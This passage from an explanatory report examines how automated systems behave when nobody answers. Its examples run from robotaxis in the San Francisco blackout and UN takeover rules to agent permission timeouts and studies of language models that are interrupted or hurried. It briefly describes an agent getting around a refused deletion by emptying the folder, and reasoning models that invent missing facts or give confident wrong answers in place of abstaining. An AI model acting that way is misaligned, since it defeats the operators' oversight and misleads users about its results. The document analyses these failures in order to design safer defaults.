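*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies a similar test to actions that need a person's approval. It treats a referral as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. If no operator can respond in that time, the system must refuse the action. The test is too lenient if it uses the average wait. In the first row of the table, the average wait is only half the time available, but 37% of the replies still come too late.

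Spending more time on one draft means a longer wait for every draft behind it, and *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in its model of people who check AI drafts. In the quieter case above, five more seconds per scan would raise the average wait from 20 seconds to about 42. The radiologist might become more accurate, but the hospital might still get fewer correct levels before the deadline.

### Reviewers who tire

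A person's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A system that kept using a value of q measured in the early morning would overestimate their accuracy a few hours later.

Deferring too many decisions to a person can make that person less accurate. Suppose an aid handles 100 scans in a shift and correctly reads 95% of the 80 easier ones but only half of the 20 hardest. If a radiologist gets only the 20 hardest and correctly reads 95% of them, the team gets 95 scans right (76 + 19). If the aid sends her all 100 and tiredness lowers her average accuracy to 80%, the team gets 80 right. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports this pattern in a model of people who approve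 or reject the actions of AI agents. Safety was highest when the system escalated fewer actions than it could have, because each request wears down the reviewer's attention and makes automatic approval more likely. This result comes from applying a model of fatigue to scored actions, not from observing reviewers.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a system to plan for expert fatigue. It counts the cases it has sent to the expert and learns how each further one will affect later accuracy. In one of their fatigue curves, the expert's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% as they warm up, then declines towards 50%. Under a good policy, the system saves the expert for hard cases and handles some of those itself once the expert is exhausted. Their system was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, but the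 experts were simulated, and the simulation doesn't let them recover within a session, even with a break.

Mou and colleagues' system adjusts how much it defers based on whether the expert's recent decisions were right, without assuming that the expert's performance follows a particular curve. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tires over the working week. Standard learning to defer reached an AUROC of 0.79, and the adaptive system reached 0.84. AUROC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to an image with a given finding than to one without it. That gap probably overstates the practical benefit, because the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

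Another test replayed the recorded answers of three people who had labelled small photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be chance. In simulations based on the same three people, most of the gain remained when the system got no feedback and relied on the usual pattern of decline. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from that pattern.

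A system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert gets no feedback that would show she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring to her occasionally to check. The method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) does this by picking a random option in a small share of cases. It also handles experts who come and go by choosing only among those available at the time. In a hospital, random referrals would have to exclude urgent scans, where a bad choice could harm the patient.

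### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, then wait for the reply. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the outage, the company had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. They had worked in smaller outages.

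Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended the service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to their depots.

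At some point between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area. During that period, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops, and someone had to fetch it in the rest.

Some public accounts have misread these figures. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its summary of a March 2026 hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, which is nearly twice the number of vehicles. Waymo says that the count includes stops due to other drivers' erratic behaviour, heavier traffic and routine events such as a congested merge, as well as dark signals. It did not give a breakdown, so the number of cars that waited at dark signals for a reply is unknown.

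*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes how stuck Waymos affected other people. One disabled car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine heading for a working fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third. Waymo's hotline for first responders, which people used to report stuck cars, became congested as well. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and one person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

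SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after the suspension. The agency cautions that staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

The queueing models above treat requests as independent, but here a single event made many cars unsure at once. A backlog then grows quickly. If, hypothetically, 12 requests arrive each minute and the remote workers can answer 10, 110 cars are waiting after 55 minutes, and the next one will wait 11 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

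A threshold that falls with the backlog would probably have helped only partly to keep the cars moving, because a wrong decision to enter a junction can kill someone. If the harm from that error is 10,000 on a scale where M is 40, a car should ask for help unless it is 99.6% sure. A tenfold rise in M lowers the threshold only to 96%. The delayed ambulance shows that M can become very large, but no company would want its cars to enter junctions with a one-in-25 chance of being wrong. It is safer to give the cars better information, so that fewer need to ask, or to take cars off the road before the queue builds up.

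Waymo has taken both routes. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can act sooner. At the hearing, the company said it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

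Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. The timeline partly supports this view, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But an earlier stop would also have required a plan for clearing the streets, because many reports came in after 5:55 PM.

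After Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked California that month for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Waymo's cars caused backups during a flood. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that when more storms approached the following week, the company paused all service in the city from 4 AM that Monday.

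## What should a machine do when nobody answers?

During the San Francisco blackout, the Waymo cars that stopped at dark junctions kept waiting by default when their requests went unanswered. Any machine that is already acting has a default like this, even if nobody chose it. A head scan can wait in a queue while its urgency is undecided, but a car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 metres every second its software has no answer. The car's fallback action must be ready before it is needed, and must still work when the decision-making system has failed.

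### A simple controller behind a complex one

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described his Simplex architecture, which has two controllers. One performs well but is too complex for anyone to prove correct. The other performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A small piece of decision logic normally passes on the complex controller's commands, but it switches to the simple controller when the machine is about to leave the set of states from which the simple controller can recover.

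Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Bubble sort is slow but easy to prove correct, while heapsort is fast but harder to verify. A program can run heapsort first and then bubble sort on the result. If heapsort worked, the list is already in order and bubble sort finishes after one pass. If heapsort made a mistake, bubble sort corrects it and the user waits longer, as long as heapsort could only rearrange the items and not lose any. Sha's engineering example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

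For a physical machine, engineers can find the recoverable states using control theory. Let x be the list of numbers that describe the machine's state, such as its position and speed relative to where it should be. Engineers look for a matrix P such that xᵀPx shrinks whenever the simple controller is running, and scale P so that every state with xᵀPx ≤ 1 is within the machine's safe limits. A machine that starts in that region then stays there as long as the simple controller is running.

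This also gives the complex controller a deadline. Suppose a car travels at speed v, its simple controller can brake at a rate a, and switching over takes τ seconds. It can stop before an obstacle at distance d if

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the stopping distance is 10 + 50, or 60 metres. A route planner can keep computing while the obstacle is further away than that. If it has no safe plan by then, the simple controller brakes, and the decision logic does not need to determine whether the planner has crashed or is only slow.

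Simplex's guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine and accurate measurements. If both controllers rely on a camera system that has missed a pedestrian, the simple controller will be just as wrong as the complex one. Simplex also assumes that some safe action exists. For a car, that action is usually to stop, but the law has to set how long the car should first wait for its driver to respond.

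### Ten seconds to take the wheel

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that can keep their lane for long periods without the driver's help. It applies to roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists, and allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The driver need not steer but must stay available to take over. When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it asks the driver to do so by issuing a "transition demand". If the driver does nothing, the following happens.

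| Time since the request began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, suspends entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration if it had none |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the "minimum risk manoeuvre", with hazard lights on |
| Until standstill | Slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
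| After standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until a person moves the car |

In the legal text, the 10 seconds are the minimum time the car must wait after the request before starting the manoeuvre ("earliest 10 s"), though they are often taken for a time limit on the driver. The legal paragraph gives no latest time. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin to stop at once. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting.

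A car travels a long way while it waits for the driver to respond. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 to stop at 4 m/s², or 524 metres in all. At 60 km/h the total is 201 metres. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires it to prompt the driver early enough that the car would stop before the event if the driver never responded. For an unexpected event, such as a load fallen from a truck, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. The car may then have much less than 524 metres left, so it has to keep driving and avoiding obstacles while it waits.

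A sleeping driver can delay the stop further. The system may rely on signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, that are up to 30 seconds old. When it no longer has two such signs, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before it issues the request, and then waits at least 10 more. A car that used all of this time would begin to stop 55 seconds after the driver's last sign of availability. At 130 km/h, it would have travelled about two kilometres by then.

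When a driver responds by grabbing the wheel, the system must also confirm that they are attentive before handing over control, for example by checking where they are looking. This requirement does not apply if the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating.

The regulation requires the car to stop in the area that carries the least risk in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or, failing that, its own lane. Systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre must do so if that is needed to reach the chosen area. A manufacturer may offer speeds above 60 km/h only if its system can do this, presumably because a stationary car in a fast lane is a serious hazard.

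### How long drivers take

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control of an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which drivers took about three seconds on average to respond. Most of those studies had tested emergencies, but Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading a magazine.

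The slowest responses took 25.8 seconds without the magazine and 21.0 seconds with it. If a car began its manoeuvre at second 10 and braked at 4 m/s², it would stop by about second 14 from 60 km/h and second 19 from 130 km/h. At either speed, it would have stopped before the slowest drivers in both groups responded. Eriksson and Stanton warn manufacturers against designing for the average driver, and the car's ability to stop without help makes a 10-second wait tolerable for slower drivers.

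These times also somewhat understate how long drivers need, because they end when the driver takes control rather than when the driver is driving well. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A handover recorded as complete at second 6 may therefore be followed by another half minute of unsteady steering.

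### The rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, which cover automated driving much more broadly. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others, support the rules. The rules apply both to cars that need a fallback user and to cars that do not. The glossary *Automated Driving Roles* defines a fallback user under these rules as someone inside the vehicle who must be correctly seated and able to take over. A remote worker like those who answered the Waymo cars therefore does not count.

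If a fallback user is missing or fails to respond, the car must put itself into a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The legal wording may be less complete than this summary. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists several changes that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council proposed in late September 2026. One would require the car to end the handover and enter the safe state if the user is not suitably engaged when the time runs out. Another would add the same duty when there is too little time for a handover or the car cannot complete one.

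The sponsors call the second change a clarification. They evidently think the adopted text does not state the duty clearly enough, even for a user who never responds, which is the clearest case of a handover the car could not complete. Their proposals would also cover users who respond badly, such as by taking the wheel before finding their glasses. A working group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

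The new rules also give manufacturers more freedom than Regulation 157 does. In the minutes collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative explained that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, its documented argument that the car is safe, than on strict tests with pass marks. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules also don't prescribe how the car reaches a safe state or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

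This flexibility lets a capable car do better than stop in traffic, but it makes the manufacturer's choice of default harder to check. The draft guidance had also said that a car without a fallback user could meet a lower standard than a car with one. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, corrects this by stating that both must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place once they have left the conditions they were built for.

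Rules for remote help are still at an early stage. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from October 2026 that suggests possible requirements for how a car should perform when it expects remote support but does not get it.

### Waiting a second in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

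The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then did not brake for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The company called this delay "action suppression" and had introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the test driver time to take over. But the car did not alert her during that second, and she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

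By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash. Uber had programmed it to brake hard only when doing so could prevent a collision entirely, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows what the second cost. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.2 m/s) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed at that point would have been

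√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 m/s,

or about 17 mph. Brakes take time to build up force, so the real figure would have been higher, though any reduction improves a pedestrian's chances. The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which Uber had disabled while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

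The Board named the test driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. It was reasonable to check before braking, since needless hard braking can cause a crash from behind, but carrying on at nearly full speed during the check was a mistake. A car that starts to brake can release the brake a second later if the hazard turns out to be a plastic bag, with only a jolt to its passengers, whereas it cannot recover the 19 metres it covers while waiting. Uber removed the suppression after the crash.

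### Pulling over in San Francisco

In the Cruise crash, the car made the opposite error by moving when it should have stayed where it was. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the car's behaviour. According to their reports, which Cruise published in January 2024, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which its default was to move out of traffic. It had also lost track of the pedestrian and had not detected that she was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

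Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor scrape because it clears the lane for ambulances and protects the passengers from the traffic behind. The problem was that the car chose between its defaults using the same perception software that had just misread the collision. Under the Simplex principle, the fallback should depend as little as possible on whatever may have failed. A car that moves after a collision needs to know much more about what is under it than a car that stays still. It should therefore move only if it has positive evidence that the way is clear, and losing track of a pedestrian it has just hit is evidence that the way is not clear.

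Another reason for the taxi to stay stopped is that stopping can be undone. It may block a lane for some minutes, but it can move as soon as a person has looked underneath. The delay can be serious if an ambulance is behind it, but at the moment of the crash there was strong reason to expect that someone was hurt close by.

### A weapon that runs out of time

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If a weapon cannot do so, the January 2023 version requires it to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version mentioned only the time, and the 2023 version added the area and other constraints on the operation.

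An operator's silence never counts as permission to continue. For example, a drone may have orders to attack a radar station within 20 minutes. The commander may have set that limit because friendly troops or a civilian convoy will arrive afterward. Once the limit passes, the facts behind the original permission may no longer hold, even if the drone's software identifies the radar with high confidence.

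Terminating an attack can also cause harm. A drone that breaks off its attack still has to come down somewhere. A defence system that stopped firing to ask for instructions could be disastrous for a ship under missile attack. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. But it exempts them only from that review, and an expired time limit still does not count as consent. The commander has to set a time limit beforehand that suits a missile attack.

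### When a permission request expires

Software agents face a milder form of the same problem many times a day. An agent that manages files or writes code may need its user's approval to delete a folder or run a command, and the user may be away. Developers have chosen different defaults for what the agent does when it gets no answer.

Some systems treat silence as a refusal. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, once described a 60-second limit for the developer's approval function to reply. If it didn't reply in time, Claude would assume the answer was no and try a different approach. In GitHub Actions, an automation service, a job fails if reviewers don't approve the deployment within 30 days, according to GitHub's documentation. *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows*, from the cloud company AWS, recommends ending sessions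 that are still waiting for user input and telling users what went wrong and how they can finish the task themselves.

After a refusal, an agent may reach the same result in a way that requires no permission, for example by emptying a folder it was not allowed to delete. An expired request should therefore block the effect as well as the particular command. AWS also suggests automatic retries "where appropriate". That restriction is necessary because, although repeating a search does no harm, repeating a payment whose confirmation was merely late could charge a customer twice.

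Others let the agent pause. LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, another toolkit for agents, describes an interrupt that saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely for a person. This preserves the work done so far and lets the user approve the request hours or days later. However, the documentation warns that the interrupted step runs again from its beginning when the agent resumes, so an email sent earlier in that step could go out twice. The situation may also change during the wait. A folder the agent wanted to delete on Friday may contain somebody's new work by Monday, so the agent should check that the situation still matches what the user is approving.

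Few developers treat silence as approval for anything risky. Roo Code, a coding assistant, offered a limited form of approval by silence. Its documentation describes a setting that makes the assistant pick its own first suggestion if the user does not answer a follow-up question in time. This is convenient for a question about the colour of a button, because the user can change the colour later in seconds. Applying the same rule to deletions or payments would defeat the purpose of asking, because requests would be approved whenever the user was away. An attacker who had tricked the agent into making a harmful request would only have to wait for the user to be absent.

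### Reversibility and the cost of delay

A simple comparison explains most of these choices. Suppose an action is wrong with probability q and then does harm H, and that a person would make the right decision after a delay. If the action is right, the delay costs D. Acting without an answer is better on average only if

q·H < (1 − q)·D.

If somebody can undo the action, H is only the cost of undoing it and of any harm done in the meantime. Suppose an agent could restart a shop's website, which has stopped responding. There is a 10% chance that this is a mistake, a mistake would cost $20 to fix, and waiting until the owner wakes up would cost $500 in lost sales if restarting is the right choice. Acting has an expected cost of $2 and waiting one of $450, so the agent should restart the site. Now suppose it could delete old backups to save $50 of storage overnight. The chance of a mistake is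 only 2%, but losing the wrong backup could cost $100,000. Acting then has an expected cost of $2,000 and waiting one of $49, so the agent should leave the backups alone.

The agent estimates q itself and may be wrong. In the second example, even a large error in q would not matter, because the agent would have to be about 40 times less likely to make a mistake before deleting became the better choice. Where the two sides are close, the developer has more reason to prefer the reversible action, because a wrong estimate then does limited damage.

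A machine should not always stop when nobody answers. Stopping is easy to verify and often reversible, but delay is also a harm and can be irreversible. If a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance, its owner can move it later, but the patient may die in the meantime. The UN experts have not settled how to judge such cases. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a group drafting guidance on the new rules postponed deciding how to treat a collision that may have been caused partly by where a car chose to stop.

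Some machines have no safe way to stop. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, and a pump delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure may kill the patient if it shuts off because a nurse has not confirmed the next dose. Frequent stops also tempt people to remove the safeguard. Uber's action suppression was a response to false alarms, and a company whose cars stop whenever they are unsure what they have detected will be under pressure to do something similar. If machines stop whenever they get no answer, anyone who can jam the radio link can also stop a whole fleet.

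These objections are good reasons not to make stopping a universal rule, but they are weak reasons to treat silence as approval. In most of these cases, a third action does less harm than either. The car can slow down while it checks a hazard, and the agent can carry on with reversible work while its request to delete the folder waits. The pump can sound an alarm and continue at the last dose a nurse confirmed. That dose needs a time limit too, because the right dose changes with the patient's condition, so a doctor has to decide in advance how long the old one remains safe.

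## What do language models do when cut short or told to hurry?

An automated car follows a routine that engineers wrote for when a driver ignores its warnings, but language models usually have no such routine for when time runs short. Their behavior then depends on their training, and researchers have had to run experiments to find out what they do.

Interrupting a model requires access to its reasoning as it writes. The companies that sell the leading models do not provide this access, so researchers have mostly interrupted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The evidence on leading models comes instead from experiments that measure how well they manage their time on long tasks.

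### Stopping a model in mid-reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They first let a model solve each problem without interruption and recorded the length of its reasoning. Then they cut the reasoning off after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length, inserted a message, and let the model continue.

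They mainly tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which have 8 to 24 billion parameters, and repeated the tests on several others, the largest with 120 billion. The tasks were school problems from GSM8K, harder ones from MATH-500, problems from the American mathematics contest AIME, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS takes more than six minutes on average to solve one of these programming problems on a data-centre processor, so a user could well lose patience.

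The researchers interrupted the model in two ways. In a forced stop, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model had to answer. A stricter version also started the answer, for example by opening the box for a mathematical result. In a request to hurry, they inserted a sentence saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible, but did not limit how much longer the model could reason.

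In most cases, the later a model was forced to stop, the more accurate its answers were. These models therefore behave roughly like anytime algorithms, although nobody designed them that way. Magistral was a partial exception, since on programming problems it did slightly better when stopped late than when left to finish.

The harm from stopping early depended on how much reasoning a model normally spent on a problem. Wu and colleagues sorted the AIME problems by this measure. For the three main models, an early stop made almost no difference to accuracy on the problems with the shortest reasoning, but clearly lowered it on those in the middle. It had little effect on the longest because the models usually got those wrong anyway.

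### Reasoning that moves into the answer

On the contest and programming problems, models that were forced to stop reasoning early often continued to reason inside their answers, which grew to as much as ten times their usual length. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In one example, a model was writing a program to find which roads in a network are essential to the shortest route. It filled the middle of the program with dozens of lines of comments in which it tried one condition after another, and wrote twice that it was stuck.

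If reasoning leaks into the answer, a forced stop may not be enough to meet a deadline. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and its answers normally take 300 tokens, an operator might reserve six seconds for the answer. An answer ten times as long would take a minute. Leakage also makes short reasoning look better than it is on the usual charts of accuracy against reasoning length, because they don't count the reasoning that has moved into the answer.

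Writing the start of the model's answer for it made its mathematical answers shorter but less accurate. This had little effect on programming, where the model could still reason in the code comments. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes gave a result before working it out. Asked about three people's ages, it gave 12 as its boxed answer, explained its calculation step by step, and ended with 24, so software that takes the first result would get a different answer from software that takes the last.

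### Quitting when told to hurry

Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less after a request to hurry, while Magistral hardly changed. A request that came 90% of the way through sometimes made the output longer, because the model used more tokens on the request than it would have needed to finish. Accuracy on the easier problems stayed about the same.

On the contest and programming problems, some runs ended their reasoning almost at once, which Wu and colleagues call panic, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. They define panic only by the output, counting any run in which the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left for text. When the researchers labelled 50 runs by hand, their labels matched this rule in 90% of cases.

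GPT-OSS made an arithmetic error on a lottery problem after it was asked to hurry. It had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one of them wins the grand prize, so the chance of the grand prize, given a prize, is 1/115. After the request, the model wrote that it had everything it needed, divided 1/210 by 115/210, and got 1/105. One more line of checking would have caught the error, but the model presented the result with no warning.

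According to the paper, quitting accounts for over 90% of the new errors when the request comes at the 30% point, and for up to 80% of the loss in performance. The shares can differ because hurrying may also correct some wrong answers. Suppose it spoils ten right answers, nine of them in runs where the model quits, and corrects five wrong ones, all in runs where the model quits. Quitting then accounts for 90% of the new errors but only 80% of the net loss, or four answers out of five.

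Neither figure is the share of runs that quit. GPT-OSS-20B quit most often among the main models. On AIME, it quit in 30.5% of runs when the request came at the 30% point and in 4.6% when it came at the 90% point. On programming problems, it quit in at most 8.3% of runs.

Larger models were not safer. GPT-OSS-120B quit in 52.8% of runs, compared with 30.7% for the 20-billion-parameter version. A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters shortened its reasoning more than the 8-billion version did, and lost a good deal of accuracy on AIME when the request to hurry came early. This may be partly because larger models are better at following instructions, and they were told to be quick. Qwen3-8B also quit more often when asked for brief reasoning from the start. It quit in 13.1% of AIME runs with Chain of Draft, a method that keeps each reasoning step very short, compared with 3.8% without it.

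An operator who knows the deadline should therefore probably let the model reason undisturbed, then force it to stop reasoning early enough to leave time for a long answer.

Wu and colleagues also interrupted models with corrections to the problem they were working on. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In roughly 80% of the errors, the model had doubted the correction and carried on with the old version. The researchers then added a sentence, worded as the model's own, saying that the correction really came from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of questions but only partly on the harder ones. All the corrections in these tests were genuine, and the added sentence would presumably make a model accept a false correction too.

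### "Time's Up!"

A model cut off without warning may not have written an answer. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to reserve a few tokens at the end for the answer. They tested 30 open models on GSM8K and MATH-500 under token limits. The prompt told each model to conclude when the words "Time's Up!" appeared. The software inserted those words 25 tokens before the limit, followed by the opening words of a final answer.

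Every model did better this way than when the software cut the text off at the limit, except when the limit was long enough for most answers to finish. The order of work also mattered. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for a quick answer first, then a check. The table gives the highest accuracy that any of the 30 models reached with each prompt.

| Problems and limit | Best with a quick answer first | Best with step-by-step reasoning |
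|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 50 tokens | Qwen-2.5-32B, 57.6% | Sky-T1, 38.4% |
| GSM8K, 150 tokens | Qwen-2.5-32B, 88.8% | Gemma-2-27B, 76.9% |
| MATH-500, 100 tokens | Qwen-2.5-32B, 50.2% | Qwen-2.5-72B, 44.0% |
| MATH-500, 200 tokens | Qwen-2.5-32B, 60.4% | Qwen-2.5-72B, 48.8% |

On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the reasoning model Sky-T1 scored 87.6% with 4,096 tokens, while Qwen-2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model without special training in long reasoning, scored 81.0%. When Sky-T1 had only 200 tokens and gave a quick answer first, its score fell to 53.6%. Among models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-32B led up to about 1,000 tokens. Among those with 7 billion, a version of Qwen trained on mathematics led between 300 and 1,200 tokens. The reasoning models needed enough tokens to finish before they overtook these two.

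Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones when the limit is tight. Reasoning step by step with a limit of 150 tokens, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 48.1% of the GSM8K problems, while the 14-billion-parameter version solved 39.0%. The larger model's solutions were longer, so the limit interrupted more of them. When both gave a quick answer first, the larger model led by 82.8% to 78.2%. Larger models also take longer to produce each token. On a single processor with a limit of only a few seconds, the 7-billion model was the best choice, but the 14- and 32-billion models overtook it as the limit grew.

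A quick answer followed by a check serves the same purpose as the triage aid's coarse pass, but some of the models could not follow this pattern. The DeepSeek models always reasoned at length first, whatever the prompt asked for, and gained little from it.

### What this says about leading models

Sun and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now well behind the best. The models in the interruption study are newer, but most are small. Wu and colleagues tried to include a closed model, GPT-5.4-Mini, by switching off its hidden reasoning and asking it to write its thoughts and its answer in separate fields of an ordinary reply, so that they could interrupt the thoughts. The model showed leakage, quitting and doubts about corrections.

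However, the model performed far below its normal level in this arrangement, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the result as a test of its real reasoning. The result shows that a commercial model can fail in these ways, but how often the leading models do so in normal use remains unknown. GPT-OSS-120B quit more often than GPT-OSS-20B, which is a reason not to assume that the problem disappears in larger models, although this compares only two models.

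### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

A model without a well-supported answer could say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. A response counted as an abstention if the model said it didn't know, said it was uncertain or pointed out what was missing.

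Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. On average, the reasoning models were 24% less likely to abstain when they should have. They did worse even in mathematics and science, which their training had focused on. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the resulting problem.

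When the researchers raised the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it got more of the answerable questions right, but it abstained on unanswerable ones at the same rate or less often, depending on the question set. The other open reasoning model showed the same trend. OpenAI's o1, the only closed reasoning model in the study, gave mixed results.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, so an operator who sees only the answer would miss them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion a few months later, finding that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. A prompt listing when to abstain raised the abstention rate for both kinds of model, without many more needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes the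 underlying weakness, and suspect that training rewards definite answers too strongly.

This evidence applies only indirectly to deadlines. The benchmark's questions lack information that more time would not supply, whereas a model that has read half the slices of a scan could answer later. Models might find unfinished work easier or harder to recognise than a missing premise. Both works also predate the current leading models by more than a year.

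### Can agents tell how long they have been working?
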